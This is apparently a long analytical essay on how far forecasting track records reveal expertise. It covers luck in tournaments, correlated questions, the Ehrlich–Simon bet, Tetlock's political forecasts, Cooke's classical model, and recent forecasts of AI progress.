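Picking the winner out of a crowd is riskier than comparing two people chosen beforehand. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests of 100 questions. A forecaster whose typical error was 10 points beat one whose typical error was 20 points 92% of the time. But when 300 people competed, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate people had errors that happened to fall in the right direction. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous acknowledges that the model treats people's errors as independent,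 when in reality they would often share them. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of an expert who became known for a good record, since hundreds of others may have records that nobody looked at.

### Questions that share an answer

The calculation for A and B also assumed that the questions were independent, but questions about the same subject in the same few years rarely are. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in September 2024 forecasting American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a forecaster who guesses the winner correctly may seem to have been right dozens of times.

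If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the success rate over n questions is as uncertain as it would be over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 33 questions carry the information of 33/7.4, or about four and a half. The typical weight of the evidence for A falls from 20 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, and the chance that the record favours B rises from one in ten to more than one in four. Adding questions hardly helps, because the formula never goes above 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case.

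A correlation of 0.2 is hard to notice. Two events that each have a probability of 80% both happen 64% of the time if they are independent and 67% of the time with this correlation. The remedy is to spread the questions over different subjects and, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, over separate periods, so that no single election, recession or technical breakthrough determines most of the answers.

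### What spoils an informal record

People usually judge experts on a few predictions they remember, not on a complete list. Someone who makes 100 predictions by tossing a coin will get about 50 right, and can then publish a list of 20 successes without saying anything false. Selection can also make an expert look worse than she is. Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that a top scientist may take on only very difficult questions, and that people may prefer to share their more controversial beliefs. A fair comparison therefore requires both experts to answer every question on a list made before the outcomes were known. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

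People give too much credit for bold predictions that come true. Suppose a crash occurs once in twenty years, and one commentator puts the chance at 90% every year while another puts it at 5%. The first will be famous for having predicted the crash, but has an average Brier penalty of 0.77, compared with 0.05 for the second. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment, and their results from laboratory experiments and professional forecasts are consistent with this. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this is because people who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions.

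Prizes have a similar effect, even in contests that use a proper score. Under such a score, honest answers give the best result on average, but a contestant who wants to finish first needs an unusually good result. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the chance that each was correct. Public attention works like a prize because it goes mostly to the winner.

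Hindsight can distort a record even if the grader is fair. Someone who reads an expert's old writings after an event knows what happened and will tend to look for passages about it. News reports introduce a similar bias because they mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that a set of forecasting questions written from news stories included one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

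Deadlines can also bias a score. A claim that something will happen by 2036 can prove true at any time before then, but it can't prove false until 2036. If someone grades a batch of such claims in 2030 and counts only those that have resolved, every answer will be yes, and whoever expected the most change will seem the most accurate. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that could have resolved either way by the grading date.

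A score means little without a baseline. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. The geologist G. K. Gilbert soon pointed out that someone who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Finley did have some skill, since he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, but he also gave 72 false alarms. Gilbert's measure, which subtracted the successes expected by chance, gave Finley 0.22 out of a possible 1.

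When something has been changing steadily, the natural baseline is that the trend will continue. An expert who said in 2000 that computers would be much faster by 2010 was right, but so was anyone who extended the trend. Where a market exists, its prices are a more demanding baseline. MacKay won the York mathematicians' contest on the 2010 World Cup by 0.002 over a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds. A convincing margin would have been about ten times as large. About half of the top 15 to 20 contestants did worse than someone who gave a win, a draw and a loss a probability of one third each.

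### The Ehrlich–Simon wager

The most famous attempt to settle an expert dispute by prediction was a bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich believed that population growth would exhaust the planet's resources and drive up their prices, while Simon believed that people would find substitutes and new supplies. In 1980 Simon let Ehrlich choose any resources, and Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each metal and agreed that Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the basket had risen by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

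Many people took Ehrlich's loss as proof that scarcity was not a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%, and the period he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him. However, these periods overlap, and only ten separate decades fit into that span. If each decade were a coin toss, Ehrlich would win at least six out of ten about 38% of the time, so the 61.6% win rate is weak evidence that he was right.

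The winner changes when the bet is rerun in other ways. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) considered each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that the two men would have won about equally often. Its author still sided with Simon, because prices have fluctuated around roughly the same level since 1900 while annual production has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* used a different set of prices and found that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900.

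The bet between Simon and Ehrlich was a poor test of their dispute. Both men had theories about the long run, as Simon said in his original challenge, but ten years of metal prices depend largely on recessions, politics and speculation. If the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have counted in Ehrlich's favour. The five metals were also not independent tests, because a recession lowers demand for all of them. If the correlation between them were 0.5, for instance, they would provide only as much information as about 1.7 independent questions.

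No one set a baseline either. A writer for the Mises Institute later asked what futures traders had been predicting in 1980. If they already expected prices to fall, Simon's forecast showed no more insight than theirs.

### What a public bet adds

Even a badly chosen bet has advantages over an exchange of articles. Simon and Ehrlich had to agree on what they were predicting, a date and a source of prices, so neither could later say he had meant something else. A bet also makes it costly to state beliefs one does not hold, and the loser cannot easily drop it from his record.

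Bets are closely related to scores. Suppose B is willing to trade at his own probability, selling for 60 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A believes the chance is 80%, so under Kelly betting, the strategy for making her money grow as fast as possible in the long run, she should stake half of it each time. Her money is then multiplied by 4/3 whenever the event happens and by 1/2 whenever it doesn't, the same ratios that measured the evidence for A. As MacKay explains, the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's gain equals the difference between the two sides' log scores, so when the evidence for A reaches 20 to 1, she has twenty times the money she started with.

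A single bet gives much less information, because it shows only that each side found the terms acceptable, not how confident either was. If Ehrlich had been 90% sure that prices would rise and Simon 60% sure that they would fall, the fall would have favored Simon by a ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6. If Ehrlich had been only 60% sure, the ratio would have been 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Simon always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, but the bet didn't reveal how likely he thought that was. A bet is more informative if both sides publish their probabilities with it.

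A refusal to bet is also hard to interpret. The person may dislike gambling, be short of money, suspect that the wording favours the other side, or not believe what they have been saying. Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on terms for a rematch, but that doesn't show whether either had lost confidence. Accepting a bet can be hard to interpret too, because a well-known commentator may value the publicity more than the stake.

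In a bet about catastrophe, the concerned expert also could not collect her winnings if she were right, but the sceptic can solve this by paying first. Suppose he gives her $100 now, and she promises to repay $110 in 2100, adjusted for inflation and interest, if there has been no catastrophe. She thinks there is an 80% chance she will have to repay, so her expected cost is $88, while he expects to receive almost $110. Both think it a good deal, so taking the bet shows that they mean what they say. But the result will come too late to be useful in deciding who is right.

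### Whether a novice can grade the record

Once someone has written down the questions, the probabilities and the outcomes, anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate the scores. It is harder to judge whether an event fits the wording, how predictable it was, what a sensible baseline forecast would have been and how many of the questions depended on the same cause. An outsider can check a closing share price, but probably not whether an AI system has "made an original scientific discovery". Opponents can help by agreeing on the wording, the baseline and a neutral judge before either knows the answers, so that a novice needs to trust only that both sides accepted the terms.

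Experts can read one another's records more easily, but acting on them too early can make the records less informative. Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to estimate the bias of a coin. Each tossed it once per round, and all could see everyone's Brier scores for predicting the tosses. When they also adopted the opinions of whoever had the best scores so far, they ended up less accurate than when they ignored one another, and their reputations became a worse guide to who was right. The early leaders were often lucky, and once the others had copied them, everyone's predictions were too similar for later scores to distinguish them. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 results before listening to anyone.

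Huang's scientists at least got a new result every round, and each result was direct evidence about what they wanted to know. On a hard-to-test question, a novice has to judge experts by how well they predict other results, ones that anyone can check within a few years. This helps only if experts who predict those results well are also more likely to be right about the question in dispute.

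## When accuracy on answered questions carries over to unanswered ones

An expert with a better record than her opponent may have been luckier, or she may be good at a kind of question that has little to do with the one in dispute. A simple model shows how much of her lead remains after accounting for both possibilities.

### A model of transfer

Suppose a large group of experts have answered the same list of questions. Their scores differ partly because some are more skilled and partly because some had better luck. The share of the variation that comes from skill is the record's reliability. It is also the correlation we would expect between their scores on this list and their scores on another list of the same kind. What we want to know, however, is how good each expert is at the untested question, so we also need the correlation between that skill and skill on the list. Then

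expected lead on the untested question = observed lead × √reliability × correlation between the two skills

where both leads are in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely a group's scores are spread. The square root is there because a score with a reliability of 0.5 has a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with the skill behind it.

If one expert leads another by one standard deviation on the answered questions, the reliability of their scores is 0.5, and the skills needed for the answered and untested questions have a correlation of 0.2, her expected lead on the untested question is 0.14 standard deviations. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, she has a 54% chance of being the better judge of that question.

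| Reliability of the record | Correlation between the skills | Expected lead | Chance that the leader is the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 83% |

With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited record would add only two percentage points. The better judge may still be wrong about this particular question.

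Nobody can directly measure how well accuracy carries over to a question that has no answer yet. We can only measure how well it has carried over between questions that do have answers, and hope that the disputed question is similar. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* gives a playful example. If some economists accepted, before it was respectable, that people reached the Americas earlier than archaeologists then believed, should we now take their economics more seriously? The essay also reports a survey of readers of Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning, in which readers' calibration had correlations of between 0.06 and 0.13 with their opinions on subjects such as global warming and immigration. This is weak evidence that accuracy carries over, because most of those opinions have no agreed right answer.

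A correlation across the whole population could also mislead us about experts. People who believe in Bigfoot and astrology may well be wrong about many other things, which would produce a correlation even if no expert had a general talent for being right. A test that only screens out cranks would not help us choose between the concerned expert and the sceptic, because both would pass it.

### When experience produces skill

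The correlation should be higher when an expert learned to answer both kinds of question from the same experience. But people don't always learn from experience. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when they do. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree, but largely accepted the same two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and people must have long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

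Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. The infected infants showed detectable signs, and the nurses had seen many infants and soon learned which ones were ill. A stock picker also gets quick feedback but has little to learn from it, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

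Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and the hunches came true. A warning that prevents a catastrophe misleads in the opposite direction, because it later looks like a false alarm.

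Even a real expert may be skilled at only part of the job. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman was particularly interested in professionals who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments and become confident, then make long-term judgments on which feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They may feel just as sure of the long-term judgments, but Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

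Strictly speaking, no hard-to-test question meets the conditions. Experts can make up for this by practicing on similar questions with shorter deadlines, or by using a well-tested theory like the one that predicts eclipses. An AI researcher, however, quickly finds out whether a new training method improves a system but has had no practice at judging how a society copes with machines more capable than people, and no tested theory connects the two questions.

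Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the worst category, environments with practically no valid cues. They ask readers to imagine how the twentieth century would have gone if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work as evidence.

### Political forecasts over years and decades

Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years and collected more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He asked them questions both inside and outside their fields. They typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or growing stronger, Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock then scored their calibration and how well they assigned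 higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says his major finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. They also struggled to predict events in their own subjects more accurately than people from other fields. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they had trouble beating a rule that assumed things would happen as often as they had before. They were less accurate about more distant events.

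Kahneman and Klein concluded from this that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, object to this kind of reading. The main study covered events one to five years ahead, so it had no direct evidence on longer forecasts. It also did not find that experts were as bad as chimpanzees throwing darts, although some reviewers said it did.

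Evidence about longer periods is scarce because it takes so long to collect. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most arguments on either side just list a few forecasts that look prescient or foolish in hindsight. However, Tetlock had also asked some people in 1988 and 1997 to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score all three sets. Participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power after at least one test explosion. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change in 40 cases, through secession, war or negotiation. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

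The groups were small. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 34 counted as experts on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could only choose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points.

The experts did clearly better on proliferation, with an average Brier penalty of 0.034 against 0.057 for the generalists. When the experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. But on borders, the experts' penalty was 0.097 and the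 generalists' was 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results also suggest that skill can last over time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that happened than to one that did not. On proliferation, this was 98% for the experts' five-year forecasts and 97% for their 25-year forecasts. For the generalists, it fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, it fell from 86% to 75%.

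But this evidence is weaker than it looks. The main significance test treats 126 combinations of country, starting date and period as separate cases. A country went nuclear in only ten of them, and all ten concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so the experts' success at spotting new nuclear powers is based on two or three independent events. The experts also gave fewer false alarms, which is a better sign of skill, though some of the countries were easy to rule out.

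The political scientist Daniel Treisman offered an explanation for the difference between the two subjects that Tetlock and colleagues find convincing. He argued that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can keep track of who has them. Borders change for many different local reasons, and few people are experts on both Sudan and Quebec. If he is right, an expert's short-term success should carry over best where the same few causes will still matter decades later.

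The forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts put it at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, lower than the generalists' 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. But the two groups nearly agreed on the longer forecasts, with the experts at 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100, and the generalists at 30% and 42%. The experts' better record therefore doesn't help settle those forecasts. Similarly, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest on threats to humanity, accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with how much long-run danger people foresaw.

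The nuclear forecasts show another danger in relying on records. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average penalty on this question would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely get better scores for every year in which it doesn't happen, whether they are right or lucky. The same is true of the sceptic about AI. If the concerned expert spreads her 20% probability of catastrophe evenly over the years to 2100, ten years without one favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03, though a count of successful forecasts would credit him with ten out of ten.

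### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and governments often need numbers that nobody can measure in time, such as how far a radioactive plume would spread. The most developed way of using test questions to help estimate them is the classical model of the risk analyst Roger Cooke, which Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Experts answer the questions of interest along with some seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. The organisers then weight the experts by how well they did on the seed questions.

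For each question an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. If she is well calibrated, over many questions about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into the four intervals that these numbers create. With M seed questions, if *s* is the share of answers that actually fell into an interval and *p* is the share expected, one adds up over the intervals to get

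2M × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a figure at least this large by chance. The usual calculation uses the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation for ten questions. Scores close to 1 are good, and those below 0.05 are poor.

An expert could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score,

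Σ *p* ln(*p*/*u*)

where *u* is the fraction of the whole possible range that each interval covers. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over everything possible scores zero, and narrower ranges score more. In the simplest version, the expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score.

For example, ten seed questions might have the answers 10%, 35%, 38%, 44%, 47%, 52%, 57%, 65%, 75% and 88%. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each of three experts gives the same three numbers for every question.

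| Expert | Numbers given | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 51.7% |
| Moderate | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.173 | 47.7% |
| Confident | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.6% |

The confident expert gave by far the most informative ranges, but six of the ten answers fell outside them and she had expected only one to, so she has almost no influence. Suppose the three experts put the chance of a dam failing at 30%, 10% and 1%. Equal weights would give about 14%, while the classical model gives about 20%.

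The example also shows a weakness in the calibration score. The cautious expert has the highest score possible with ten questions, even though none of these experts can tell one question from another. Hanea and Nane describe a stranger case, in which two experts give identical answers except that four of one expert's middle numbers are exactly right. Because of how the model assigns exact hits to intervals, she scores 0.39 and her less accurate colleague scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences when both scores are respectable. But the weights depend on those differences, as they do for the cautious and moderate experts here.

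### Whether the weights improve predictions

There are good reasons not to trust all experts equally. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), they compare performance-weighted and equally weighted combinations of the experts' judgments in those studies, which each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. The performance-weighted combination scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 32 of the 33 studies.

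That result makes the model look better than it is, because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, proposed leaving out one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights and testing the new combination on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined. Chance alone would produce at least nine wins about 21% of the time.

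Cooke replied with an example to show that Clemen's test is biased. One expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. Ten tosses give five heads and five tails, so both experts deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If we leave out a tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast becomes 68% heads, which gives the omitted tail a probability of 32%. If we leave out a head instead, it also gets 32%. Over all ten tosses, this makes the performance-weighted forecasts look about a hundred times worse than equal weighting, because (0.32/0.5)^10 is about 0.01.

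Cooke is right that the test penalizes the model for a question that was withheld from it. But his example also counts against using small records. If one toss can change the weights from equal to 4 to 1, the weights are weak evidence about the experts. Real scores are similarly unstable, since removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

A fairer test leaves out several questions at a time. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better that often would be about 0.1%.

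On the questions left out, the performance-weighted combination won because its information score was about twice the equally weighted one's, even though its calibration score was only about 75% as high. Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision. An engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall may prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrower one that is more likely to miss it.

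All these tests measure how well performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others, so they measure the reliability of the record in the transfer model. They cannot show how well performance on seed questions predicts performance on the questions of interest, because researchers rarely learn the answers to those.

### What would make a fair seed question

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions from the same field as the question of interest, with answers that will become known soon after the experts reply. If the question is how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, for example, the organisers could ask about recent years just before an official report comes out. If no such questions are available, they can ask about past results that the experts have not seen, or about a neighbouring subject. In one study of a new combination of parasite and oyster, the experts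 answered seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane regard past results from a neighbouring subject as a last resort.

The answered and unanswered questions should also involve the same task. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities depend on one another. If skill doesn't carry over between two tasks in the same field, we should not assume that skill at predicting next year's events carries over to predicting events at the end of the century.

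Good seed questions for an AI catastrophe by 2100 are hard to find. Questions about next year's AI systems are on the right subject, but they are mostly about what a product can do. Questions about past disasters are about a more suitable kind of event, but a well-read expert may already know the answers. A large set of questions about rare events in other fields could show whether the sceptic's very small probabilities are reliable. If he gave each event a 0.12% chance and was right, about one in 830 would happen. Few records include that many such questions, and Tetlock's participants could not give a probability between 0 and 10%.

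A fair question would require both experts to use the reasoning that leads them to disagree about the catastrophe. Suppose the concerned expert expects disaster partly because she thinks companies will release systems they know to be dangerous. Asking whether any company will do so in the next two years would test that part of her argument, but asking how an AI system will score on a mathematics exam would not. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opponents take turns proposing questions they expect the other side to get wrong.

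Some parts of the argument, such as whether humanity would recover from a collapse, have no short-term equivalent. In research on artificial general intelligence, people have only begun to collect even the easier questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

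### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can build up records much faster than people, and their accuracy is now close to that of the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people selected for accuracy in earlier tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction sites, and a program generates others from economic, financial and similar data. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A Cassi AI system had also ranked above them on the questions from prediction sites, which depend more on judgment about unusual events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

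In FutureEval, a contest that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points on 99 questions that both teams answered. The professionals typically gave about 1% more probability to what happened, for instance 50.6% instead of 50%, and the difference could easily be luck. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. The professional team's lead had been 20 points, or about 22% more probability, in the second quarter of 2025.

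An AI system can answer thousands of questions, so luck need not have much effect on its record. If 100 independent questions give a reliability of 0.5, then 1,000 give 0.91 and 10,000 give 0.99. If skill on the tested questions has a correlation of 0.2 with skill on the untested one, a lead of one standard deviation on the record would predict a lead of 0.14 standard deviations on the untested question after 100 questions, 0.19 after 1,000 and 0.20 after 10,000. The gain would be smaller if the system answered all the questions in a few months, because the same events would affect many of the answers.

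AI systems might be more useful for measuring the correlation. Researchers could train several systems only on texts written before 1990, ask each of them thousands of questions about 1991 and 2015, and see whether the systems that did best on 1991 also did best on 2015. They would have to make sure the training texts contained no later information. They would still have to decide whether the years to 2100 will resemble 1990 to 2015 closely enough for the result to apply.

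## What the records of people forecasting AI show

Until a few years ago, nobody could score most predictions about AI. Since 2022, several groups have recorded exact forecasts, and enough outcomes are now known to compare the accuracy of those who expected rapid progress and those who did not.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

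On AI, however, the experts did better. Four of the questions asked about tests that AI systems passed sooner than most participants expected:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
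| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same general improvement in language models led to all four results. With a correlation of 0.5, the four questions would provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio would be about 5 to 1.

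The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters did, which turned out to be right for AI but wrong for climate technology. There were too few questions to tell whether the experts understood AI better or simply expected a lot of whatever technology they worked on.

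Individuals in both groups also forecast less accurately than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

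Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how much danger participants foresaw by 2100. This rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one, because luck accounts for much of the difference between scores on 38 questions. If the scores had a reliability of 0.5 and skill had a true correlation of 0.2 with beliefs about risk, the expected correlation in the data would be only 0.14, and a study of 169 people would miss it slightly more than half the time. For now, the tournament gives no reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more.

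More of its questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

### Forecasts that events overtook

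In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. One of its questions uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the panel's eighth survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

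Such surprises have changed some minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panellists' answers with those they gave nine months earlier, on a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040. Experts had moved up by 0.20 points and superforecasters by 0.39. The superforecasters, who had been the slower group in 2022, now had slightly the earlier date for artificial general intelligence: 2047, against the experts' 2050. (Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely.)

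Benjamin Todd, a panellist who had argued in March 2025 that such systems might well exist by 2030, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

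Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but he often still underestimated it. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Superforecasters also guessed too low when they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July.

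Todd had already published a case for fast progress, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, so his review is not a neutral sample. Many of the misses also share one cause, the continued fast trend, so they should not count as separate failures. Most forecasters, however, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Forecasters looked more accurate in a larger survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. They overestimated the result on a programming test, predicting 88% when it was 80.9%, and underestimated the result on a hacking test, predicting 62% when it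 was 82%. They badly underestimated the combined revenue of three leading companies, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Some participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For each of the five benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it. For revenue, only 58% did. So these forecasters were fairly well calibrated about what AI systems could do but overconfident about revenue.

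The survey also compared participants who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group's benchmark forecasts scored very slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). Such scores may never separate the two camps. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects decades more work, can predict similar benchmark results and still disagree about how close those results bring us to machines that can replace workers.

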